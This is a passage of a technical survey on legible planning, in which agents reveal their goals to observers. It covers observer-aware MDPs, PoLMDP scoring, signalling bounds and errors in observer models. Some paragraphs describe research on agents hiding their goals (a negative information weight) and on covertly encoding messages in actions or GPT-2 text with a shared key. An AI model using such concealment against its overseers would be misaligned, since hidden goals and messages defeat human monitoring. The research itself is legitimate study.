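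The problem remains hard if the agent is restricted to stationary policies, which always treat a given state the same way, whatever happened before. Miura and Zilberstein also proved that finding a good stationary policy is NP-hard even when each action has only one possible outcome, so again no polynomial-time method is known. The proof uses formulas whose clauses each have three variables. The agent makes a separate choice for every appearance of a variable, so it could call the same variable true in one clause and false in another. The belief again records the choices, and the agent gets the reward only if they are consistent.

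These proofs don't cover the legible planning problems described so far, because they need at least one type per variable, and so the number of types grows with the formula. With two goals, the belief is a single number, and there are only three patterns of zero and non-zero probabilities, too few to encode a long formula. The two-goal case may still be hard, since another proof might encode the same information in the digits of that number.

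The reward in the proof also differs from the usual legibility reward, which only measures how far the belief is from certainty in one true goal. The proof's reward can require some types to remain possible and the agent to rule out others, in whatever combination the formula specifies. A smaller mismatch is that the proof relies on probabilities of exactly zero. The Boltzmann rule with a finite β gives every available action some probability, so zeros could come only from transitions that differ between goals.

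Later hardness results have the same limits. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the agent send messages as well as act. They prove that this extended problem is PSPACE-complete by treating the original OAMDP as the case with no messages. Lepers and colleagues prove the same for an observer with a partial view by converting an OAMDP into their model. Both proofs rely on the 2021 construction, so they don't show whether planning is hard with two goals or with the usual legibility reward.

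### Searching over beliefs

The experiments show how hard the problem is in less contrived cases. Miura and Zilberstein tested two search methods on mazes, block stacking and an autonomous vehicle approaching a crosswalk. The vehicle problem has 31 vehicle positions, five speeds and 11 pedestrian positions, for 1,705 states in total. In one version, the observer is unsure whether the vehicle is aware of the pedestrian. The most legible policy for an aware vehicle is then to brake immediately until it stops.

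One of the methods, AO\*, finds an optimal policy by repeatedly extending the most promising incomplete one. It works best with an estimate of how good the unexplored parts could be, but Miura and Zilberstein had no suitable estimate for these rewards and ran it without one. With limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO\* failed on some maze problems and some pedestrian-awareness problems, although each had only two types. It did better on block stacking, where it could discard much of the search space.

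Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder. In a few cases it made little difference, because the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first several steps.

The other method, UCT, simulates many possible runs and devotes more of them to actions that have worked well so far. It started from the ordinary optimal policy, which ignores the observer, and ran up to 100,000 simulations. UCT improved on that policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. But its answer isn't guaranteed to be close to optimal if it stops after a fixed number of simulations.

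The reported times don't include calculating Q-values for every state, action and type. This probably matters little with two types, but the calculation could take a large part of the total time with thousands of goals, so these times can't be extrapolated to goal sets that large.

In their 2024 tests with messages, Miura and Zilberstein used five candidate goals in the mazes and ran 10,000 simulations before each step. Messages add computation because the agent must choose a move and a message together. Nine moves and up to five messages (counting silence) give as many as 45 combinations per step. Splitting the choice into two stages lets the search drop a bad message without trying it with every move. This helped most in a task where a robot sorts rubbish, and less in the mazes.

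Another approach is to round the beliefs. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid, so a form of value iteration works again. A second version concentrates on the states and beliefs that look most promising. Both have theoretical guarantees, which the existing method lacks, and the second performs about as well as that method at any given point in the computation.

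A belief grid suits short lists of goals much better than long ones. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals, 1,001 over five and 92,378 over ten. The planner may need a value for each belief in every state. For a maze of 5,625 cells, that is 61,875 values for two goals and about 520 million for ten. The Q-values for ten goals take up only 281,250 entries. An agent will never reach most of these beliefs, so it helps to concentrate on promising ones.

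Lepers and colleagues solve their partially observable mazes by calculating upper and lower bounds on the best value and narrowing the gap between them. Since the value can jump between similar beliefs, they store bounds only for the individual beliefs that the search visits. They allowed one hour per problem. The gap closed more slowly for legibility than for predictability, partly because the legibility maze was an open space with many routes.

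The legible policies improved modestly on the ordinary optimal policy. The total penalty, which combines a penalty for the observer's uncertainty with one for moving, fell from 4.12 to 3.59 for one goal and from 3.56 to 3.10 for another. The observer could see only one row of the maze, and the agent behaved oddly, returning to a visible cell several times to strengthen the observer's belief before going on to its goal. The planner needed a small penalty for each move to keep it working towards the goal, because the penalty for uncertainty nearly vanishes once the observer is convinced.

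### A score that needs no history

The PoLMDP avoids the whole difficulty by giving each action a fixed score in each state. *Guess what I'm doing* defines the reward for action a in state s, when the true goal is g, as

r(s, a) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a, g′))

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals g′. This looks almost the same as the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann rule compares one action with the other actions under a single goal, whereas this score compares one goal with the other goals for a single action. It assumes that the goals are equally likely at the start.

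Ordinary value iteration can handle this reward. For ten goals, the planner solves ten MDPs to get the Q-values and then one more with the new reward. The total time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and goals.

*Guess what I'm doing* justifies leaving out the history because each decision in an MDP is an independent event. That is true if the goal is known, because the agent's choice then depends only on its current state. But the observer doesn't know the goal, and the same goal guides every action, so earlier actions remain evidence about it.

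In the tests in *Guess what I'm doing*, the PoLMDP was much faster than a belief-tracking legible MDP by Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein. A robot moved through mazes in which each move had a 15% chance of leaving it where it was. One set of tests used mazes of 25 by 25 cells with 3 to 10 goals. The other used mazes of 40 to 5,625 states, with six goals in all but the smallest, which had room for three. Each configuration had 250 pairs of starting point and goal, and each method had two hours per pair.

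The PoLMDP solved every problem, while the belief-tracking method failed on 40% to 60% of them in most configurations. Its failure rate was lower, between 4% and 13%, only in mazes with 100 states or fewer. This suggests that maze size mattered more than the number of goals, because even the 25-by-25 mazes with three goals had the higher failure rate. Larger mazes have longer routes, so the method has to consider many more histories.

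The comparisons of speed and legibility are less complete than the failure rates. To give both methods the same number of results, the researchers kept only 100 pairs per configuration, removing the slowest runs first. They could not keep more because a failure rate of 60% leaves only 100 of the 250 pairs. Removing slow runs probably made the belief-tracking method look faster than it was, so the PoLMDP's speed advantage is, if anything, understated.

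On the remaining pairs, each method scored slightly better on its own measure of legibility across different numbers of goals, but the differences were not significant. This is encouraging for the PoLMDP, but it applies only to problems that the belief-tracking method could solve fairly quickly. Tracking the belief may matter most on the pairs that method failed to solve.

The PoLMDP also helped people predict where a robot was going. In an online study, 150 participants each watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew the destination. Those who watched a PoLMDP robot were right about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for those who watched a robot following the ordinary optimal policy. They also took less time on average, 15.7 seconds against 18.2, and rated their confidence slightly higher, at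 6.08 out of 7 against 5.78.

The difference in accuracy is the most useful of these results. The times partly reflect accuracy too, because a wrong answer was counted as taking the full length of the video. The significance test for accuracy seems to treat all 1,500 answers as independent, even though each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The gap of 15 percentage points is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a test that accounts for this. But the study had no group that watched a belief-tracking robot, so it doesn't show how much legibility is lost by using the simpler score.

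### What the score leaves out

The two-goal grid shows the difference between the score and the observer's belief. Suppose the robot has taken one step west, to (−1,0). A step north now brings it closer to both goals and has a probability of 0.44 under each, so an observer learns nothing from it. The PoLMDP still gives the step a score of 0.88, because the score directly compares the Q-values of going north, which are −5 for A and −7 for B.

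Here 0.88 also happens to be the observer's belief in A, because of the earlier step west. The score measures how much closer the robot is to A than to B. Since both goals were equally far from the start, that difference accounts for all of the robot's steps so far. If the robot instead starts at (−1,0), the observer's belief after a step north is 0.50, but the score is still 0.88.

An error of this kind doesn't always change the route. A step west from (−1,0) scores 0.98, so the PoLMDP still prefers west to north, as it should. With more goals, however, it can choose the wrong action. Suppose that A is at (−3,6), B is at (3,6) and a third goal, C, is at (−1,−1). The robot starts at (0,−1), right next to C, and takes one step north. All three goals were equally likely at first, and β is 1. Because a robot heading for C would almost certainly have gone west, the observer now gives A and B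 a probability of 0.45 each and C only 0.10. The next step could go either way:

| Next step | Observer's belief in A afterwards | PoLMDP score |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0.74 | 0.0009 |
| North | 0.49 | 0.0066 |

The observer has nearly ruled out C already, so going west would be more useful because it separates A from B. The PoLMDP favors going north instead. C is only two steps away and A is nine, so C's Q-value is far higher, and the score stays close to zero until the robot has moved well away from C. Among the shortest routes to A, the one with the highest total score goes north four times before turning west. During those four steps, the observer can't tell whether the robot is heading for A or B.

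This layout is deliberately awkward, and the maze tests suggest that most cases in practice are not like it. Another experiment in *Guess what I'm doing* fits the same explanation. It used PoLMDP policies to teach a learning program to identify which of six goals a robot was pursuing. When the examples were actions from unrelated, randomly chosen states, the program was right about 80% of the time after five examples, compared with seven for examples from the ordinary optimal policy. When the examples followed one another along a single route, there was no significant difference between the two policies. PoLMDP scores each action separately, so it should help most when the learner also sees the actions separately.

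Part of the problem can be fixed with little extra computation. With a fixed start, Dragan and Srinivasa's path-cost observer model gives each cell exactly one belief, so value iteration works without any history. Applying this model to the PoLMDP score means multiplying each goal's term by exp(β · the cost of reaching that goal from the start), which requires one extra number per goal. In the three-goal example, the corrected score is higher for west (0.79) than for north (0.50).

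With that correction, the score is exact for this kind of observer on the grid. It is still approximate for an observer who judges each action by the Boltzmann rule, because stepping south and back changes the belief but returns the robot to the same position. It also doesn't work for an observer who misses part of the route, as in the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, because the belief then depends on which earlier moves the observer saw.

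## What can be signalled when goals are many or continuous

How much an observer can learn from an agent's actions depends on how many goals there are, how similar they are, and how freely the agent can vary its behaviour while still doing its job. Faster computers make a legible policy quicker to find, but they don't increase how much the observer can learn from it.

### Goals that explain the same move

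On the two-goal grid, a first step west raises the belief in A, at (−2,4), from 0.50 to 0.88. Suppose there is also a goal D at (−3,4), one cell west of A. West and north are the efficient moves for D too, so a step west has a probability of 0.44 under both A and D. With equal priors, the belief in A after that step is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.44 + 0.06), or 0.47. With nine goals like D, it would be 0.10. The step still almost rules out B, but it doesn't distinguish between goals for which it is equally efficient.

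Later steps may distinguish A from D. From (−2,0), directly below A, west is still an efficient move for D but not for A, so under the Boltzmann rule each step north raises the probability of A relative to D. After four steps north, A is 6.8 times as likely as D.

An observer who compares path costs learns much less, because A lies on a shortest route to D. The robot starts six steps from A and seven from D. It is never more than one step farther from D than from A, so it has always made at least as much progress toward D as toward A. No route can therefore make this observer think that A is more likely than D. Masters and Sardina calculate a radius around a goal within which that goal is sure to be the most probable. For A, the radius is (6 + 1 − 7) / 2 = 0. The robot could settle the question only by stopping at A, which is too late for the signal to be useful.

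*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested goal inference with hundreds of candidate goals. Its 100 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks and typed guesses at the word it was spelling. Earlier versions of the task listed 5 to 20 words. Here the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell 145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario. The model that best matched people's guesses gave the true word an average probability of only 0.15 to 0.18, depending on how many candidates it kept, though this is far better than chance (below 0.01). The agent wasn't trying to be legible, and the goal might be easier to infer from one that was.

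The version that kept only two candidate words at a time matched people best. Its overlap with their guesses was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over every word and 0.44 between the two halves of the participants. A person may therefore divide their belief among a few goals that come to mind, not among hundreds. Such an observer might give the true goal no belief at all, rather than a small share.

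### Counting the steps

Counting the possible move sequences gives a lower bound on how many steps an agent needs to signal its goal. With four possible moves and no noise, an agent can produce 4ⁿ different sequences in n steps. To distinguish 1,000 goals, it needs a different sequence for each. Four steps give only 256 sequences and five give 1,024, so the agent needs at least five steps. After four steps, even an observer who knew which sequence the agent would use for each goal could correctly identify at most 256 of the 1,000.

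Having many goals isn't much of an obstacle in itself, because this bound grows slowly and a million goals would need only ten steps. The demands of the task matter more. If all 1,000 goals lie to the north-west and the robot must take a shortest route, it has at most two possible moves at each step, and the minimum rises from five steps to ten. The choices also narrow along the way, since a robot directly below its goal has only one efficient move left.

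Noise adds further steps. If 15% of moves leave the robot where it was, as in the maze tests of *Guess what I'm doing*, the robot can repeat the failed moves, so five successful moves take about 5.9 steps on average. Failures that send the robot in a random direction are worse, because an observer who sees only its position can't tell a failed move from an intended one.

Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, derive the exact limit on how fast an agent can signal to an observer who sees states but not actions. The highest reliable long-run rate is the largest mutual information between the action and the next state, given the present state, that any policy can achieve. Mutual information is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

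On the open grid, this formula gives 2 bits per step without noise, 1.7 bits if 15% of moves fail, and 1.15 bits if 20% of moves go in a random direction. Identifying one of 1,000 goals takes about 10 bits, or roughly five, six and nine steps at these rates.

Wu and colleagues then require the agent to keep its average task reward above a minimum. The achievable signalling rate falls faster as that minimum rises. In a ball-catching game with 27 states and three actions, their learned code sent 0.2 bits per step without error while the reward fell from 1.66 to 1.50. At that rate, 10 bits would take 50 steps. In a simpler game, an agent that copied the best policy for the task sent no information because it behaved the same way whatever the message was.

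Those messages were unrelated to the task. A robot's goal, however, usually affects which routes are efficient, so the robot may give part of the signal without taking a less efficient route, as with the opening step west on the grid.

A sender and receiver who share a code can choose from an enormous number of messages. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2021) starts with a policy that does the task well but leaves some choices to chance. Its method, MEME, uses the message to make those choices in a way that keeps the average behaviour the same. The receiver has the same policy and procedure, so it can work out the message from the actions. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, the sender transmitted one of more than 10⁷⁷ possible black-and-white images while getting the maximum score. In Pong, there were more than 10¹⁴⁵ possible images. *Computing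 Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) applies the same approach to text generated by the language model GPT-2.

This signal, like the coded paths of Bernardini and colleagues, needs a shared key, so a person watching the cart would see only a balanced pole. Without a shared key, a legible agent will often need more steps than the counting bound, as A and D show.

### Goals on a continuum

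Some goals are positions rather than objects, such as the place on a table where a robot will put down a cup. If every point on a line is a possible goal, the observer's belief is spread over infinitely many points, and each has probability zero. The usual legibility score, which averages the probability of the true goal, is then zero for every path.

One replacement for the probability of the true goal is the probability density there, or probability per unit of length. Bayes' rule still applies, with an integral over goals instead of a sum. A density can rank paths to the same goal, but it doesn't measure how sure the observer is, because its value depends on the unit (0.2 per metre is 0.002 per centimetre). Other options are the probability that the goal lies within some tolerance of the true one, the expected distance between the true goal and the goal the observer has in mind, and the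 probability of a broad region that later actions can narrow down.

The agent's best action can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at any point on the line four cells north of the robot's start, from x = −5 to x = 5. The true goal is still A, at x = −2, and the observer compares path lengths using Manhattan distance.

| Measure | At the start | One step west | Two steps west | Three steps west |
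|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density at A, per cell | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Probability within half a cell of A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Expected distance from A, in cells | 2.90 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| Probability that the goal is west of the start | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |

The first two steps west are good by all four measures. The third step takes the robot past A. This leaves it worse off by the density or the tolerance than if it had never moved, and about as well off by expected distance as after a single step. If the observer only needs to know which side the goal is on, the third step is the best of all.

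The best measure depends on what the observer will do with the information. A tolerance suits someone who has to get a hand within reach of the right spot, and an expected distance suits someone for whom a near miss is almost as good. However, expected distance does not distinguish an observer who has a rough idea of the right place from one who is evenly split between the right shelf and another two metres away, since both can give a value of one metre.

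None of the measures removes the ambiguity in this example. If the robot takes two steps west and then goes straight north, the probability that its goal is within half a cell of A stays at 0.23 all the way, because the route fits every point farther west equally well.

Research on goal recognition in continuous spaces has mostly assumed a short list of goals. In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) let the agent move freely through space but define its possible goals as a finite set of points. They score each goal with the same kind of cost ratio that Persiani and Hellström use. To save time, they replan only when a new observation suggests that the leading goal may have changed, and drop a goal when the agent's heading is more than 120 degrees off the path to it. Their navigation test used 11 points in a three-dimensional environment and 220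 recognition problems.

*Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi, 2023) made recognition fast enough for robots by replacing the motion planner with a simplified model of movement. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with maps from the video game StarCraft. The method computes sample routes to each goal in advance, summarises the shape of each route as a fixed-length list of numbers, and merges similar routes into a tree. It then compares the agent's movements with the tree's branches.

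The most accurate version of the method needed seven planner calls per problem, compared with 49 for an older method. It had an accuracy of 86.7% and a precision of 53.6%. Precision is more informative here because accuracy appears to also count the goals that the method correctly left out. The method named one goal at a time, and that goal was right slightly more than half the time. This version took 20.5 seconds to process a problem's observations, while a faster one took 0.03 seconds and had a precision of 50.7%.

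A legible planner could also use the tree to reveal a goal in stages. On one map, two of the goals share a branch until the final fork. An agent that keeps to the usual routes can't show which of the two it is heading for before that fork, but it can show which branch it is on. The planner could therefore score the observer's belief in the right branch before the fork and in the exact goal after it.

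### Rewarding information instead of modelling an observer

The methods so far either use a list of goals to simulate an observer or give the observer a code. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do neither. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, and reward the agent for behaving differently under different goals. The agent maximises

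J = E[r] + λ · I(A; G | S)

where E[r] is the expected task reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for information, and a negative λ makes it hide its goal. (Strouse and colleagues call this weight β, which already stands for reliability in the Boltzmann rule.)

To calculate the information, they compare the policy for the current goal with a base policy, which is the average of the policies for all goals:

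π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) · π(a | s, g)

Here ρ(g) is the prior probability of goal g. The base policy describes what the agent tends to do in a state when nobody knows its goal. The information is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, averaged over goals and states. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

On the two-goal grid, a Boltzmann-rational robot's first step conveys 0.24 bits about its goal. A robot that always steps west first for goal A and east first for goal B conveys a full bit, and one that always steps north first conveys nothing. A shortest route can begin with any of these three steps, so even a small λ can change what the robot does.

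Training proceeds one episode at a time. The program samples a goal, lets the agent act, and measures the divergence at every step. It then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

Advantage(t) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g) + λ · ∇ KL(π(· | sₜ, g) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ))

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The advantage is how much the total reward from this step onwards, including λ times the divergence, exceeded what the agent expected. The first term therefore makes an action more likely if it led to states where the agent could earn rewards or reveal its goal. The second term changes the policy so that the action in the present state reveals more about the goal.

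Some observers can't see an agent's actions, such as the forces inside a robot's joints. For these observers, Strouse and colleagues use the mutual information between goal and state. This requires counting how often the agent visits each state under each goal, and summing over all the other goals in every update.

Strouse and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two goals. In the first, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid had to reach the top left or top right corner. With λ at 0.025, it moved sideways towards its goal from the first step. They then trained a second agent to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the correct corner when the first was hiding its goal than when it was sharing it. When the first agent had no information reward, the results fell between these two and were closer to those for sharing, so sharing had a smaller benefit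 over ordinary behaviour. In the second experiment, a game with keys and doors, the sharing agent took the same shortest path as the ordinary one, so the evidence that the method makes an agent more legible comes only from the small grid.

### From two goals to many

The method needs only one sampled goal per update, so it doesn't have to go through the whole list of goals each time. This works for 1,000 goals or a continuous range, as long as the program can sample goals from it.

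The base policy is harder to compute because it averages over all the goals. With 1,000 goals, an exact average takes 1,000 evaluations of the policy in every state the agent visits. Averaging over a sample of goals may be accurate enough. Suppose each of four moves is the right one for a quarter of the goals, so that any move gives 2 bits of information about the goal. If the program averages over only ten goals, the true one and nine picked at random, its estimate is 1.75 bits on average.

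A bigger problem is that the average ignores what the observer has already learned. Strouse and colleagues weight the goals by their prior probabilities in every state, even when the state reveals the goal. On the two-goal grid, if the robot always opens west for A and east for B, its first step reveals the goal. A second step west from (−1,0) still earns another full bit of reward, although an observer who knows the policy already knows the goal. The PoLMDP score also ignores what the observer has already seen.

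A second neural network could fix this by learning to predict the agent's actions from the state alone. It would learn that a robot west of the start is usually heading for A. But any error in its predictions makes the measured information too high. An agent trained to share its goal could earn rewards for moves that the second network predicts badly, even if they reveal nothing about its goal.

Even a perfect estimate measures only what an ideal observer could work out. With 1,000 numbered goals, a robot that steps west for even numbers and east for odd ones conveys a full bit, but only someone who knew the rule would understand the signal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that an observer with limited abilities may not be able to decode all the information. In their test, the second agent had 200,000 training steps to learn the first one's habits, whereas a person meeting a robot for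 the first time has had no such training.

An agent may also fail to find a good signal that exists. Sokota and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner partly inspired by Strouse and colleagues. The learner had to cross a 4 by 4 grid within eight steps and convey a message on the way, and its receiver always drew the best possible conclusion from its behaviour. It did well with 8 and 32 messages, but with 128 the receiver was right only slightly more than half the time. There are only 20 six-step routes across the grid, so conveying 128 messages without missing the deadline means using the two spare steps. MEME did this almost perfectly, which shows that the learner failed because of how it learned and not because there were too few distinguishable routes.

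Sokota and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many reinforcement learning methods judge an action by its consequences in the current episode, but the value of a signal also depends on what the agent would have done with a different message. For example, a step west reveals nothing if the agent would have gone west whatever the message.

### Rewarding what each action reveals

Later methods bring back an explicit observer but keep reinforcement learning. *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds a reward for information gain, which is how much an action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal. This uncertainty is the entropy of the observer's belief, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when the observer is certain. In one example, from a maze with six exits, the observer would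 probably expect exit B at first and realise only at step 11 that the agent was heading for F. After training with the new reward, the agent's route made this clear by step 8.

Entropy is a flawed measure of legibility because it falls just as much when the observer becomes confident in the wrong goal. When the robot is heading for A, a step west raises the observer's belief in A to 0.88 and a step east lowers it to 0.12. Both steps reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.53 bits and earn the same information reward, so only the task reward discourages the misleading step east.

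Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by rewarding the agent for bringing the observer's belief closer to the true goal. In effect, the reward is the rise in the logarithm of the true goal's probability. The step west then earns 0.82 bits and the step east costs 2.07. (As printed, their formula would be infinite whenever the observer had any doubt, so their program presumably reverses or smooths it.)

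Neither version directly rewards an agent for revealing its goal early, because the gains over a run add up to the difference between the last belief and the first, whatever happened in between. On the two-goal grid, a robot that goes west first gains 1.00 bits in total and one that goes north first gains 0.97, although the second leaves the observer uncertain of the goal for four steps. With discounting that makes each step's reward count for 10% less than the previous one's, the totals are 0.97 and 0.63. A designer who uses this kind of reward therefore needs a discount, or some other penalty for delay, to get legible behaviour.

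The 2024 method was tested on teams, where delay hurts performance. In a maze of 10 by 16 cells with four exits, a leader knew the target exit and a follower had to infer it. Without the legibility reward, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As the weight on legibility increased, the success rate approached 100% and the time needed fell to about a quarter of the journey. But the team performed the task best with a small weight. At 0.01 it scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best method without legibility. At 0.1 its performance dropped sharply because the leader put too much effort into signalling.

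Liu, Pan and colleagues also tested three agents moving in continuous space, with a neural network in place of the Bayesian observer. The goal was still one of six landmarks. The best version with the legibility reward scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best method without legibility. However, another version with the reward also scored −1.88.

In that test, each agent's neural network takes the goal as part of its input, so one network can estimate values for every goal. This replaces a separate table for each goal and lets experience with one goal improve the estimates for others. How far the network generalises depends on how the input describes the goal. Liu, Pan and colleagues give each landmark its own on-off input, which contains no information about which landmarks are close together. A network that receives coordinates instead could estimate values for a point it had never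 had as a goal, as a continuous range of goals requires.

Such estimates must capture the differences between goals accurately, because legibility depends on them. On the two-goal grid, suppose a network makes a step west look half a step worse for A and half a step better for B than it really is. West still ties or beats every other move in the table as a signal for A, but the modelled belief in A after that step falls from 0.88 to 0.77. The true differences are smaller between neighbouring goals, and a network that generalises smoothly across goals is likely to blur them.

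## When the goal list or the observer model is wrong

Any of the three parts of the observer model (the candidate goals, their prior probabilities and the expected behaviour) can be wrong on its own. A wrong prior usually does the least harm because later evidence corrects it, but evidence cannot add a goal that is missing from the candidates.

### Goals missing from the list

On the two-goal grid, suppose the planner lists only A and B, but the observer also considers D, one cell west of A. After a first step west, the planner predicts that the observer's belief in A is 0.88, but it is actually 0.47. After another step west and one north, the predicted belief is 0.99 and the actual belief is 0.61.

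That observer is unsure but not misled. If the missing goal is instead C, at (−6,0), the legible route at first wrongly suggests C. After two steps west, the planner predicts that the observer gives A a probability of 0.98, but the observer actually gives A 0.28 and C 0.72. The probability of A recovers to 0.73 when the robot turns north, but an observer who had to act before then would have prepared for C.

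The error doesn't show up in the planner's calculation. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another, so their probabilities add up to one even when they all fit badly.

An observer with a short list of goals has the same problem. Suppose someone considers only A and B, but the robot is heading to a charging point far to the west. The table shows this person's belief as the robot takes five steps west, next to the beliefs of a second observer who also allows for a robot that moves at random. The second observer starts with 10% on the random robot and 45% each on A and B, and assumes the random robot takes each of the four moves with probability 0.25.

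| Steps west | Belief in A, two goals only | Belief in A, with the random type | Belief in the random type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

From the third step on, the robot moves away from both A and B. The first observer's belief in A stays at 0.99 because these steps are no more likely under B than under A. The second observer can also explain the steps as random motion, and by the fifth step thinks that explanation is probably right.

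Miura and Zilberstein use such a type in the OAMDP and penalise the agent for looking random. This also makes pointless detours less attractive. In the first section, a step south from (−2,0) raised the belief in A by as much as a step north. With the random type on the list, a step north raises it from 0.92 to 0.96 and a step south lowers it to 0.84. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, the agent made a smaller detour when it was rewarded both for revealing its goal and for not looking random.

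The random type needs no human data, only a guess at its prior, and it works for any set of goals. But it detects only behaviour that looks aimless. If the robot goes to D by taking three steps west and four north, an observer who considers A, B and a random robot still gives A a probability of 0.97 when the robot reaches D. A better "none of these" type might spread a small prior over every cell on the map, which would detect the trip to the charging point sooner. The extra planning is feasible in a maze.

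An agent can also avoid looking random without being legible. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent only for not looking random, it went straight to a visible cell that lay on the way to all three goals. This quickly ruled out random behaviour but gave little information about where the agent was going.

### How people react to exaggerated motion

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people start to doubt the goal list when a robot exaggerates its motion. Their planner starts with the path an observer would expect and repeatedly bends it to raise the legibility score. They proved that with two goals this process may never converge, because moving the path farther from the other goal always raises the score a little.

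This happens because wasted movement cancels out of their observer model. If the robot on the grid has reached (−2,0), walks two cells farther west and comes back, the model assigns A a probability of 0.98 both before and after these four wasted steps. Suppose the model also includes a "neither" option with a fixed weight of 0.05, where an efficient path to a goal has a weight of 1. The same steps then raise the probability of "neither" from 0.05 to 0.73, because they lower the weights of A and B but leave the weight of "neither" unchanged.

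For the main experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the expected path. The other six each showed the most legible path within a cost limit, which doubled with each video from 10 to 320. Each participant watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came.

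With 297 usable responses, every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the expected path. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall. The distribution of scores showed that, at high limits, people tended to answer either at the very beginning or at the end, which may explain the levelling off because the scores then gave little information about the middle of the path.

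A follow-up study with 90 people fixed the stopping point instead. Participants saw the first half of a path, named the goal, and rated their confidence and how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal. They were more confident with a limit of 40 than with a limit of 320. The printed p-value for this difference, 0.45, looks like a misprint, because the test statistic beside it is large enough to be significant. Belief in "neither goal" was clearly stronger at 320.

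People began to suspect a goal outside the list, although the question offered them that option. The study doesn't show how many would have thought of it unprompted, or whether they imagined another destination or a broken robot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest both explanations.

Their remedy, the cost limit described in the first section, restricts the planner to paths for which the observer model is roughly right, but they point out that it doesn't fix the model. They also needed about 300 people to find a good limit for one scene with two goals, and a more ambiguous scene may need a different limit.

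### The goals people suggest themselves

A designer could try to complete the list by asking people what they think an agent is doing. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning agents. In the first of two studies, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes. They said aloud what they thought was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it acted as it did.

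Of the 264 statements from the interviews, 23 were about the agent's goals. People said it wanted to explore its surroundings, avoid the ice or find the quickest way across. One said it didn't seem to have grasped the idea. Another thought it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety.

Almost none of these would appear on a legible planner's goal list, which usually contains places or finished arrangements of objects. Some of these describe how the robot travels and can be combined with any destination. An observer who considers two exits and thinks the robot may be trying to be quick, careful or thorough has six combinations to consider, and could mistake a legible detour for caution. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated scenes, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, which could instead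 look careless.

In the second study, 34 participants watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine. Hilpert and colleagues identified four kinds of goal in the 816 answers: completing the task, doing it well (for example quickly, accurately or safely), learning about the environment, and having no goal. By the last stage of training, almost no answers suggested that the robot was trying to learn about its environment.

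That study is weaker evidence about what people think of unprompted, because participants learned the robots' objectives and rewards before being asked what goals each robot had. Only in the interviews could people choose whether to mention goals, and those involved just nine people, who had heard a short introduction to reinforcement learning. The agents were also still learning, so people who thought the agents were exploring were partly right. A trained robot might prompt fewer such guesses. The studies are more useful for finding types of goal to add than for estimating how often people think of them.

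### When the priors are wrong

With a wrong prior, the agent needs more time to convey its goal. If the observer initially thinks B is nine times as likely as A, two steps west raise its belief in A to 0.86, while a planner that assumes equal priors predicts 0.98. Each step west multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.4, so the observer is roughly one step behind the prediction. The legible action doesn't change, because moving west is still the best evidence for A.

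With more goals, the prior can change which action is most legible. If the list contains A, B and C, a step west is the most legible first move only if the observer thinks C is less than 0.62 times as likely as B. Otherwise, north is. If the planner's prior makes C half as likely as B, the planner will go west, but an observer who thinks all three goals are equally likely will take this as a sign of C.

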